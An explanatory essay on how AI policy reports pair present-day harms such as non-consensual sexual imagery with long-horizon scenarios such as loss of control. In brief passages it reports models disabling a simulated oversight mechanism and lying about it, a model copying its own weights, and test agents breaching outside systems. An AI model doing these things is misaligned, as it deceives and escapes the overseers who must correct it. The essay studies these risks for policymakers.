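# Presenting long-horizon AI risk scenarios alongside near-term AI harms in policy reports

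## What are long-horizon scenarios and present-day harms, and why do reports combine them?

Governments commission reports on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) to help them decide what to regulate, fund or prepare for. Many of these reports cover both present-day harms and long-horizon scenarios. Present-day harms are documented damage from AI systems already in use, such as a fraudster using a cloned voice to trick an employee into transferring money. Long-horizon scenarios are structured accounts of how AI and its effects could develop over years or decades, and they usually include outcomes that have not yet occurred. The two rest on very different evidence, and writers who combine them must decide how much space to give each, what order to put them in and how to word them.

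The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers both present-day harms and long-horizon scenarios. It discusses AI-generated sexual imagery and, about thirty pages later, loss of control (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

People use image generators and "nudify" apps to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, mostly of women and girls. This is already happening. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them, and schools have reported pupils using the apps on classmates. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good figures for how common or severe the abuse is. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases and journalism, and victims are often reluctant to come forward.

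Loss of control is when AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on evidence up to December 2025, treated it as hypothetical. They named three conditions for it: the system must be capable enough to undermine human control, tend to use that capability, and be deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. The evidence came largely from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Models that behaved like this usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Experts disagreed about what such results imply. Some found human extinction plausible, while others thought AI would never have the necessary abilities.

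The evidence about the imagery differs from the evidence about loss of control in kind as well as strength. Researchers know that the imagery causes harm, but not how much. They can measure some of the factors that could lead to loss of control, but have to infer from those whether it would happen.

The balance can also shift quickly. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations expert body, published a brief on how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, said in the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The Panel separated what the incident showed from what might follow, and did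 not predict severe loss of control. It also used a looser definition of loss of control, under which humans need only be unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" a system. On the stricter definition above, an incident that people managed to halt does not count as loss of control, but this one is still much better evidence about these three factors than a staged test.

### Scenarios, forecasts and predictions

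A prediction is a claim that something will happen. A forecast states how likely a defined outcome is by a given date. A scenario describes a future that its authors consider plausible, without claiming that it will happen or estimating its likelihood, so that readers can think through what they would do in it.

A scenario ensemble is a set of contrasting scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, presents five, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a "take-off" in which misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office described them as "not predictions" and placed estimates of likelihood outside its scope. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) described four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues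 or accelerates. They also assigned no probabilities, because they judged that the evidence could not rule out any of the four.

The OECD has also tried forecasting. Notes from a meeting of its expert group on AI futures describe an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind to identify "the probability of potential future AI developments" (OECD, 2024). The *International AI Safety Report* includes a finished forecast, in which experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median estimate of 7.4% for the share of US electricity going to AI by the end of 2030. If the share turns out to be 3%, the estimate was 4.4 percentage points too high. It is hard to see what result in 2030 could show a similar error in the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, because the office expects the real future to include elements of all of them.

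Even a single document can use "scenario" in several senses. Bengio and colleagues use it for a type of event ("loss of control scenarios"), a set of alternatives (the OECD's four scenarios), and the middle of a range of estimates (the "median scenario" for electricity). Readers who confuse these senses could easily mistake an illustration for a forecast.

Policymakers meet this material in several kinds of document. An international scientific assessment, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, synthesises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. A government foresight report, such as *AI Scenarios 2030*, gives officials a set of possible futures to test their plans against. A risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it prepares for, usually with a score for the likelihood and impact of each. Its compilers therefore have to estimate likelihoods, which foresight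 reports often leave out.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions. A reader might naturally apply these labels to the sexual imagery and loss of control, respectively. The first question, capabilities, is whether the concern involves current AI systems or much more advanced ones. The second, impacts, is whether the effects fall now or much further into the future. The third, certainty, is whether researchers understand the issue fairly well or it is speculative. The fourth, extremity, is whether the focus is on impacts of any size or on very large ones. Each question has a spectrum of answers. Only capabilities and impacts concern time, while certainty and extremity are, in their view, closer to people's motives for working on one problem over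 another.

Even a single author can mix these meanings. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2017 careers guide by Miles Brundage, which defined near-term issues by date, as those society faces today, and long-term issues by how advanced AI would have to be for them to arise. They also show how this confusion can lead to a rebuttal that misses the original argument. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. He was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being imminent.

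Three risks from the *International AI Safety Report* fall roughly as follows on the four dimensions.

| Risk | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated sexual imagery | Current systems | Immediate | High that it happens, low on how often | Severe for each victim, but not a threat to humanity's survival |
| AI help with biological weapons | Current systems, or slightly better ones | Immediate if an attack took place | Low: practical barriers may still stop most attackers | Potentially mass casualties |
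| Loss of control | More advanced systems, on the evidence to December 2025 | Timing in dispute; lasting if nobody can regain control | Low: experts disagree sharply | Up to human extinction |

The risk that AI will help people make biological weapons is hard to classify as either near-term or long-horizon. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The risk is near-term in the capabilities it involves, but it resembles loss of control in how uncertain and extreme it is. Prunkl and Whittlestone noted that today's biased algorithms might entrench inequality for a very long time, so current capabilities could also have distant impacts. They worried that researchers who think in two camps would neglect such questions.

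Their scheme was meant for describing research priorities and needs some adjusting for policy reports. "Certainty" in particular covers both whether a harm occurs and how large it is, and the sexual imagery scores very differently on the two. But their explanation of the split applies well to reports. They suggested that a central cause is perhaps the tension between focusing on problems with extreme stakes and focusing on problems that are well understood. Report writers face the same tension when they decide how much space to give each. Prunkl has since faced it as one of the two lead writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

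### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say they aim to help policymakers with what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm the government could have prevented.

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, shows how fast the evidence ages. It reports that the best AI systems of 2025 could complete software tasks that take a person 2.5 hours, with a 50% success rate. The Government Office for Science, citing the evaluation organisation METR, put the figure at about 12 hours as of the month the report came out.

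The dilemma differs between the two opening examples. More people are victimized while policymakers wait for better data on sexual imagery, but the data improve as cases accumulate and researchers run larger surveys. Waiting for proof that AI can escape human control might mean waiting for an event that nobody can reverse. Incidents like the Hugging Face breach reduce this problem a little because they give partial evidence without the catastrophe. People who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about whether acting too early or too late is the worse mistake.

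The 2026 edition covers "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI (systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks), whether or not harm has already occurred. This definition helps explain why the report includes both AI-generated sexual imagery and loss of control. Improvements in the same technology drive both risks, and the same officials have to respond to them.

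### From two camps to one report

The division predates current AI systems. Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many AI researchers had reacted badly to warnings about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He quoted Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, who called the subject "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, replied that it was a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. Policies and collaborations set up now could shape what happens much later, so people worried about the distant future had reason to care about present problems. Researchers working on bias or privacy could in turn use that group's forecasting and contingency planning. In their two-page comment, they argued for these connections without testing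 how strong they are.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, added a more political reason. They warned that if experts quarrel in public, policymakers may start to treat them as rival interest groups. They contrasted nanotechnology, where a bitter public debate in 2003 left a caricature of the field, with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA. A few chosen cases cannot show that unity produces influence, and Stix and Maas hedge on the nanotechnology example. They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on a common policy without reconciling their deeper reasons for it. A report that covers both kinds of risk without ranking them comes close to such an agreement.

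The quarrel became public in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, known for an earlier paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the harm companies were already causing. In October, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (Price and Connelly, 2023) made the opposite case in *Nature*. Bengio had signed the pause letter but also took established harms seriously. His *NAIAC written statement* (Bengio, 2023) to a US government advisory committee listed the risks in one sequence, starting with well-researched ones such as bias and then moving to misuse he expected within one to three years.

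Delegations from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the agreed text published by the UK Government, lists fairness, privacy, bias, accountability and human rights among the issues that governments need to address, and calls all of them "critically important". It also warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable general-purpose models. However, it does not treat present-day and frontier risks equally, because its closing agenda for joint work concerns frontier risk, beginning with a shared, evidence-based understanding of it.

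The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) acknowledges that participants disagreed about which risks to prioritise. It says they also noted that work on frontier risks does not rule out work on existing harms, and that they wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency. The host government wrote the summary, so it may well overstate how much participants agreed.

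On the summit's second day the countries agreed to support a scientific report. The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out its mandate. Bengio would chair the report, which would have a narrow scope limited to frontier AI and would summarise existing research without recommending policy. An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out the following May. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, said in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) that the UN climate panel's reports had inspired the first full edition. That edition covered more than the mandate suggests, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped those subjects for 2026 to complement broader assessments such as the UN panel's.

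## How do the main reports select and arrange the two?

Anyone writing about both fraud and loss of control has to decide which other risks to group with each. The main reports have sorted risks by cause, strength of evidence, time and impact, and the choice affects what a reader is likely to notice. One report groups loss of control with chatbots that invent facts, and another groups it with AI-assisted biological attacks. The reports also leave out some subjects, for reasons that range from the state of the science to the wording of a UN resolution.

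### By cause

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers scams and sexual imagery, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover reliability failures and loss of control. Systemic risks, which result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, cover the labour market and human autonomy (people's ability to form their own goals and act on them).

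Sorting by cause helps a government work out who should act. Police can pursue a fraudster, but they can do little about a model that writes faulty code for an honest customer, which the developer has to fix. If AI reduces hiring of junior staff, there may be no culprit, and ministries of employment and education have to respond.

The malfunctions category is the awkward one because it combines current harms with a hypothetical one. Users already encounter reliability failures such as invented facts, flawed code and misleading advice, while loss of control was hypothetical on the evidence available to Bengio and colleagues. Grouping them is defensible because in both a system can do something nobody intended, and both get more dangerous when AI agents act without a person there to step in. But Bengio and colleagues also stress that loss of control would require much greater capabilities and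 sophisticated use of them to undermine oversight. Someone who reads only the table of contents could easily conclude that loss of control is just a bigger reliability failure.

The risks are also hard to separate by cause. Bengio and colleagues describe one route to loss of control in which a person deliberately tells a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less of it. That would count as malicious use if classified by cause. They discuss a slower route, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI, partly under human autonomy, a systemic risk. Loss of control is therefore spread across all three categories.

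The section on loss of control is more careful than its place in the contents suggests. Bengio and colleagues take the three conditions for it one at a time. Under capability, they list seven abilities that could matter, including deceiving people, recognising a test and copying itself to other computers. They then report that AI agents at the time lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, and that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud computing companies require. In one laboratory study, however, a model copied what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) to new servers. Some sub-headings state the limits of these systems directly, such as "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible".

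As for propensity, a system might use such abilities against people's wishes because someone told it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Bengio and colleagues describe one way misalignment can happen, using the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

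The last condition is the deployment environment, which covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with access to a cloud platform might be able to set up new computing resources for itself, while a customer service chatbot cannot.

Breaking the risk up like this lets people who disagree about extinction still agree on some policies. A minister who thinks AI will never be able to escape human control may still want to limit what an agent can do on an energy grid. It also makes new evidence easier to place, as Bengio's comment on the Hugging Face breach showed. The weak point is the word "current", because evidence goes out of date so fast that a statement about what AI cannot do needs a date.

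Bengio and colleagues use the same template for every risk: key information, changes since the last edition, evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers. This makes a hypothetical risk look rather like a documented one, but it also requires the writers to admit what they do not know about both. Loss of control gets about eight pages, more than any of the other seven risks, while AI-generated content and criminal activity, which includes fraud and sexual imagery, gets about five. Page counts are a crude measure, and an uncertain risk takes longer to explain than a familiar one, but the allocation fits the stated aim of concentrating on what remains particularly uncertain.

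### By strength of evidence

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the most capable AI models, and asked three senior academics and policy researchers for advice on how to govern the technology. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) takes its account of the risks, including their three causes, from the first *International AI Safety Report*. It then summarises the evidence in two groups, which it also attributes to that report.

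The first group has "clear and established evidence of harm" and contains scams, non-consensual sexual imagery, child sexual abuse material, bias, reliability issues and privacy violations. The second has "unclear but growing" evidence and contains large-scale labour market effects, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Sorting by evidence separates reliability failures from loss of control, which are next to each other when risks are sorted by cause.

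Readers can see from these lists which risks are documented, and can challenge any entry that seems misplaced. Because the evidence for the second group was inconclusive, Bommasani and colleagues looked for policies that would produce more, such as requiring companies to disclose more, giving outside researchers access to models and setting up a system for reporting harmful events. Such policies are a sensible response to uncertainty, whatever one thinks of the individual risks.

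The lists help much less in deciding what matters most. The evidence for both a fall in hiring and the loss of human control over AI was incomplete in 2025, but the two have little else in common. Even within the second group, some experts thought the risks were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. The first group hides a different kind of uncertainty, because there may be clear evidence that a harm such as sexual imagery occurs but poor figures on how common it is.

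Evidence also changes faster than reports do. Bommasani and colleagues released a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. They noted that evidence had grown in those three months for both loss of control and AI helping novices with weapons. In April, OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues still kept both risks in the "unclear but growing" group.

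Hacking now belongs on the other California list. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues counted cybersecurity among the areas with robust empirical evidence, and reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI. An official relying on the California lists eight months after publication would have been wrong about hacking. This is a reason to revise such lists often, but they are still useful because a reader can at least tell which entry is out of date.

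### By time

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, published its first report in July 2026. The executive summary puts documented harms first, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes, and severe, sometimes fatal, mental health incidents linked to chatbots that reinforce whatever a user believes. In the next paragraph, which begins "Looking ahead", the panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

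This is probably the most natural order for a sceptical reader, who learns that AI already harms people before reading that it could do so on a vast scale. However, the division between the two paragraphs does not follow the evidence very closely. Fraud is among the best-documented harms, but it appears under "looking ahead" as a possible use of advanced AI by novices. The finding that AI agents already violate instructions in some cases also appears there. The Panel lists the gradual erosion of reliable information among present harms, but says in its chapter on evidence gaps that the path from individual conversations with AI to such social effects "remains poorly understood".

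Only the summary is arranged this way. The United Nations (2026) announced the findings under seven domains, including the economy, human rights and democracy, and child safety. An education or health ministry can find its own part quickly, but comparing risks is harder. In the domain on security, systems and the environment, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the prominent risks from misaligned AI as bias, deception, sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of flattering and agreeing with its user) and loss of control. The list doesn't show that bias and sycophancy have documented victims while severe loss of control does not.

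The United Nations announcement was more selective than the summary. It quoted Bengio saying that science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, spoke of risks "to our species". It did not mention deepfakes or the deaths linked to chatbots, so a journalist who read only the announcement would have got a different balance from one who read the summary.

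Another way to sort by time is to rank the same risks over a short period and a long one, as the World Economic Forum does in its yearly report on global risks. *Global risks 2034*, from the 2024 edition, ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th for severity over two years and 6th over ten. This was one of the largest rises of any risk, and *Global risks 2034* says it likely reflected the possibility of systemic or even existential harm as AI spreads.

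The World Economic Forum ranking probably counts much of AI's present harm under other risks, leaving mostly future harm under "AI". AI's 29th place therefore doesn't show that it was doing little damage in 2024. Misinformation and cyber insecurity have their own entries, and AI contributes to both. They were the most prominent technological risks over two years and still ranked 5th and 8th over ten. Ranks are also relative, so AI could climb simply because people expect some other problem to fade.

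The UN's Global Risk Report gives almost the opposite timing. It placed AI and frontier technology in the earliest of three periods, followed by a new pandemic in 2032–2039 and a space-based event in 2040–2050, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*. The UN's category for AI is broad enough to include inequality, bias and misinformation, which may explain much of the difference. Even so, a policymaker could cite the UN ranking to show that AI is a problem now and the other ranking to show that it is a problem for the next decade. Prunkl and Whittlestone's complaint about "near-term" and "long-term" applies to both rankings, since neither separates the date of a harm from the kind of AI that would cause it.

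### By impact and urgency

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report, and the contributors included European researchers and Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Ó hÉigeartaigh had co-written the 2019 comment arguing that near- and long-term concerns about AI belong together.

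They divide risks into five areas by what the risks affect. "Misuse and criminal" risks include fraud and cyberattacks. "Information integrity" covers false and misleading content. "Critical system" risks arise when AI fails, or people rely on it too much, in areas such as healthcare, finance and energy. "Social cognition and structural" risks build up slowly in employment, education and people's capacity for independent judgment. "Catastrophic and existential" risks include loss of control, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

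For each area, Qiao and colleagues give one line on the evidence and another on severity. For misuse, they record many incidents and substantial actual harm. For catastrophic risks, they report "limited real-world exposure", with evidence mainly from tests of models and expert judgment, but potentially severe consequences. This fixes the main fault of the California lists, which grouped a hiring slump with a catastrophe because the evidence for both was weak.

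They also use different evidence for different risks. They use model tests for dangerous capabilities and incident records for actual harm, and rely on expert assessments for long-term and extreme outcomes. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the media logged about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. Qiao and colleagues caution that these are media reports, so growth in the records is not the same as growth in harm. A report that ranked risks by such numbers alone would put fraud near the top and leave out loss of control almost entirely, because incident counts exclude events that have not happened.

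To set priorities, they drop the five areas and sort situations by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long there is to intervene. A risk with no victims yet can therefore be urgent if the window for action is short, which an ordinary division into "now" and "later" would miss. The two dimensions give four responses:

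- Harm that is urgent but local calls for rapid containment.
- Harm that builds up slowly across society calls for long-term monitoring.
- Harm that is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse calls for testing before release and a way to intervene afterwards.
- Everything else can go through routine management.

Qiao and colleagues particularly emphasize safeguards before deployment for advances that could lead to superintelligence, and say developers should proceed cautiously until they have established that it is safe and controllable. But they set no thresholds for urgency or consequences, so two officials could put the same risk in different quarters of the diagram and neither could show the other was wrong.

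Giving catastrophe its own heading makes it hard to overlook, but also brings in events whose actual effects were much smaller. Qiao and colleagues cite the incidents of summer 2026, in which models under test reached real systems outside, as evidence of catastrophic and existential risk. Judged by their actual impact, these were intrusions into companies' computers and would fit at least as well under misuse or critical systems. They were evidently classified by what such behaviour might lead to. That judgment about the future may well be right, but Qiao and colleagues present their scheme as sorting by impact.

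The table shows where six risks fall in each arrangement.

| Risk | By cause (Bengio and colleagues) | By evidence (Bommasani and colleagues) | By time (summary by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | By impact (Qiao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Malicious use | Clear and established | Looking ahead | Misuse and criminal |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Unclear but growing | Both documented and looking ahead | Misuse and criminal |
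| Biological attacks | Malicious use | Unclear but growing | Looking ahead | Misuse and criminal; catastrophic |
| Reliability failures | Malfunction | Clear and established | A limit on capabilities, outside the passage on risks | Critical system |
| Job losses | Systemic | Unclear but growing | Under governance | Social and structural |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Unclear but growing | Looking ahead | Catastrophic |

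No two columns group the six risks in the same way, even though the reports share sources and people. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and reviewed the California draft. Bommasani later joined the writing group for the 2026 safety report, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of its informal reviewers. The UN panel cites that report repeatedly, and so do Qiao and colleagues. The differences in arrangement therefore have more to do with purpose and audience than with different evidence. All four reports warn about loss of control, but because of this overlap, their warnings are not four independent findings.

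### What the authors left out

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered a wider range of risks than the 2026 edition. Bommasani and colleagues' summary of it lists seven systemic risks: labour market disruption, the concentration of AI research in a few countries, market concentration, single points of failure, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bias came under a separate category, malfunctions. Of these eight topics, only the labour market still has its own section in the 2026 edition.

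Bengio and colleagues leave broader subjects to bodies such as the UN panel, but they also give a scientific reason for the change. They argue that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited, so a careful review is most valuable there. Bengio adds in a foreword that the decision followed "extensive consultation", but he doesn't name who asked for it. Civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed a draft.

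Bengio and colleagues' selection is better explained by a focus on what the most capable systems can do than by thin evidence. They kept sexual imagery and fraud, although they say that harms from AI-generated media now have robust evidence. They left out environmental harms, although the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about them, partly because nobody measures energy use, water use and waste in a standard way. These harms also involve advanced AI, since the Panel links growing demand for computing to the training of ever larger models. A boundary based on capabilities is reasonable, and it would exclude the environment because a model's electricity use is not a capability.

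The division of labour with the UN has worked better, though with gaps. The UN panel had not yet published anything when the 2026 safety report appeared in February. The panel's July report covers bias, privacy and the environment, and the panel plans a separate brief on the environment. Neither report now covers copyright in any depth. The UN report mentions it only in passing, once in connection with legal clarity over training data and once in a list of laws that may need to adapt.

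A more basic objection is that a document called the *International AI Safety Report* signals to officials what counts as safety, whether or not its authors intend this. Leaving out bias could suggest that a system that wrongly rejects job applicants from one group is unfair but not unsafe. The authors do say plainly what they omitted and where else to look, and a narrower report has more room for each risk and is easier to keep up to date. But splitting the subjects between two bodies works only if officials read both reports, and even then they will struggle to compare, say, bias with loss of control, because no single group has weighed one against the other on the same terms.

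In a foreword to the 2026 report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, takes a wider view of safety, writing that for India and the Global South it is "closely tied to inclusion" and to the readiness of institutions. Vaishnaw calls for fair access to computing power and data, and mentions concentration of power, which has no section of its own in the report. The British minister's foreword, by contrast, presents shared understanding as a way to build trust and speed up adoption. India was about to host the next international AI summit, so Vaishnaw had a diplomatic reason to speak for countries that use AI but build little of it.

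The link between safety and inclusion is practical as well as diplomatic, as an example from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows. Tigrinya has between 7 and 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and AI systems handle it badly. Machine translation has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a statement that the patient has been given intravenous insecticides. Classified by cause, this is an ordinary reliability failure. But an English-speaking patient would be much less likely to face it, because developers have trained and tested their models on only a small fraction of the world's languages. The Panel also reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data. A classification by cause can include such cases, but it doesn't record who bears the risk.

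Sometimes a report's mandate decides what it covers, with little regard to the state of the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues list large-scale job losses among the risks of AI but do not examine AI's effects on work, because they understood the governor's request to be about governing the most capable models. They also leave out the environmental effects of data centres. The resolution that created the UN panel limits it to non-military matters, so the Panel does not discuss autonomous weapons and treats the military side of biological and chemical misuse as outside its remit. Qiao and colleagues also exclude military AI, although they call it an important part of safety governance. The UN panel's report and Qiao and colleagues' report both discuss how AI might escape human control, but officials who rely on either will find almost nothing about military uses of AI.

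## How is a set of scenarios built, and what does it leave out?

When a report on AI leaves out a present-day harm such as fraud, readers who know the subject will notice, but a missing future scenario is much harder to spot. People who write sets of scenarios start from dozens or hundreds of combinations of events and publish only a handful. They drop some because the events contradict each other, some because they seem unlikely, and some because policymakers would learn little from them. A reader who doesn't know why a scenario was dropped may mistake an editorial decision for a finding about AI.

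### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how British officials built their government's first set of AI scenarios, which they wrote quickly, in time for the Bletchley summit of November 2023. They first listed 27 factors that mattered for the future of AI and were hard to predict, such as how openly companies would release their models and how much global conflict there would be. They then grouped these factors into five critical uncertainties: AI's capability, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and the geopolitical context.

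Each critical uncertainty became an axis with two extreme outcomes for 2030. On the safety axis, for instance, either safety measures keep pace with AI and people can interpret what models are doing, or safety work has fallen behind but organisations have put AI into critical systems anyway because it is useful. The officials called this an "unrealistically binary simplification", but two outcomes on each of five axes gave them a list of 32 combinations they could work through.

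They cut this list with morphological analysis, a technique for working out which values of several variables can occur together. They checked each outcome against every other and eliminated combinations that looked implausible or incoherent. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the pair fixes two of the five axes and leaves three free. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts then voted to help pick a final five that were diverse and interesting.

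All 13 scenarios had already been judged plausible, so the eight that lost the vote must have been dropped for another reason, perhaps because they resembled a chosen scenario or seemed less instructive. The five published scenarios are a sample of plausible futures selected for variety rather than likelihood.

### The 2026 scenarios

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published an update in which it rewrote all the narratives and the evidence behind them. It kept the earlier critical uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth, labour displacement, which it had previously treated as part of adoption. How widely firms use AI is a separate question from how many workers it replaces, and the new scenarios set different levels for the two.

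In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and wary organisations limit what AI may do. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download come much closer to the best proprietary ones, and attackers use them heavily. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. Most people keep working alongside it in Augmented Growth, but firms use it to replace many office workers in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system has hidden goals of resisting human control.

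The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on the six axes.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

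These scores come from the headings of the narratives. The written descriptions of the charts differ in places. In them, for example, Slow Burn scores about 5 for security. A 5 is a good outcome for security but a bad one for jobs, so a larger shape on one of the office's radar charts doesn't mean a better future. The ends of each scale are also relative, so capability 1 still means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026, and security 5 still allows for some malicious use.

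The design's best feature is that four of the scenarios form two pairs with equal capability, so a reader can ask what else makes the scenarios in each pair differ. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have very different security, which shows that weak AI isn't necessarily safe. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, displacement is 2 in one and 4 in the other.

The office recommends testing a policy against all five scenarios. Suppose a department wants a person to approve every important decision that an AI system recommends. That would suit Slow Burn, where AI still needs people to step in occasionally. In Augmented Growth, people still review AI's work, but relying on it has weakened many workers' skills. In Transformation Economy, people override AI less and less, and in Take-Off they almost always rubber-stamp recommendations they struggle to understand. Officials can therefore see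 that human approval alone is a weak safeguard without knowing which scenario will occur.

### The missing capable and secure future

Two extremes on each of six axes make 64 combinations. We can estimate how many of these the five scenarios match by counting scores of 1 and 2 as low, 4 and 5 as high, and 3 as either. Take-Off has no 3s, so it matches one combination. Transformation Economy has one 3 and matches two. The other three scenarios have two 3s each and match four each. None of the matches overlap, so the five scenarios together match 15 of the 64 combinations, or just under a quarter.

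Leaving out the other 49 combinations isn't a fault in itself, since many would be incoherent or dull and few people would read 64 scenarios. The Government Office for Science says its scenarios aren't exhaustive. But the set omits one future that policymakers would want to think about.

At capability 1 the security scores are 4 and 2, and at capability 3 they are 5 and 4. The only scenario with capability 5 has a security score of 1. On a plot, security would hold up well as AI improved and then collapse at the highest capability, but the collapse reflects only how that one scenario was written.

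The office's annex on critical uncertainties justifies the pairing on the grounds that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, and that the lag may grow as progress speeds up. This is a reasonable argument, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the scenarios. The office also once considered a different pairing coherent. Its 2023 set included Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. That scenario was still worrying, since one system in it may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully. For 2026 the office merged it with a scenario about unpredictable AI, lowered the safety score to 1 and called the result Take-Off.

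AI in Augmented Growth can do most of what a remote worker does, and the office calls it "highly capable", but the set has no scenario in which AI far exceeds experts and stays under control. Such a future could still bring mass unemployment, or give one government and a few companies enormous power over everyone else. Take-Off has both problems, but it also has a deceptive AI system. It is the only scenario at its level of capability, while the other two levels each have more than one, so a reader can't separate the effects of extreme capability from those of failed control.

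The gap also affects backcasting, another exercise the office recommends, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. Officials who hope for very advanced AI that people can control will find no such future in the set and will have to write their own. A sixth scenario would fix this, but a sentence explaining why the set doesn't include one would take less work and prevent most of the confusion.

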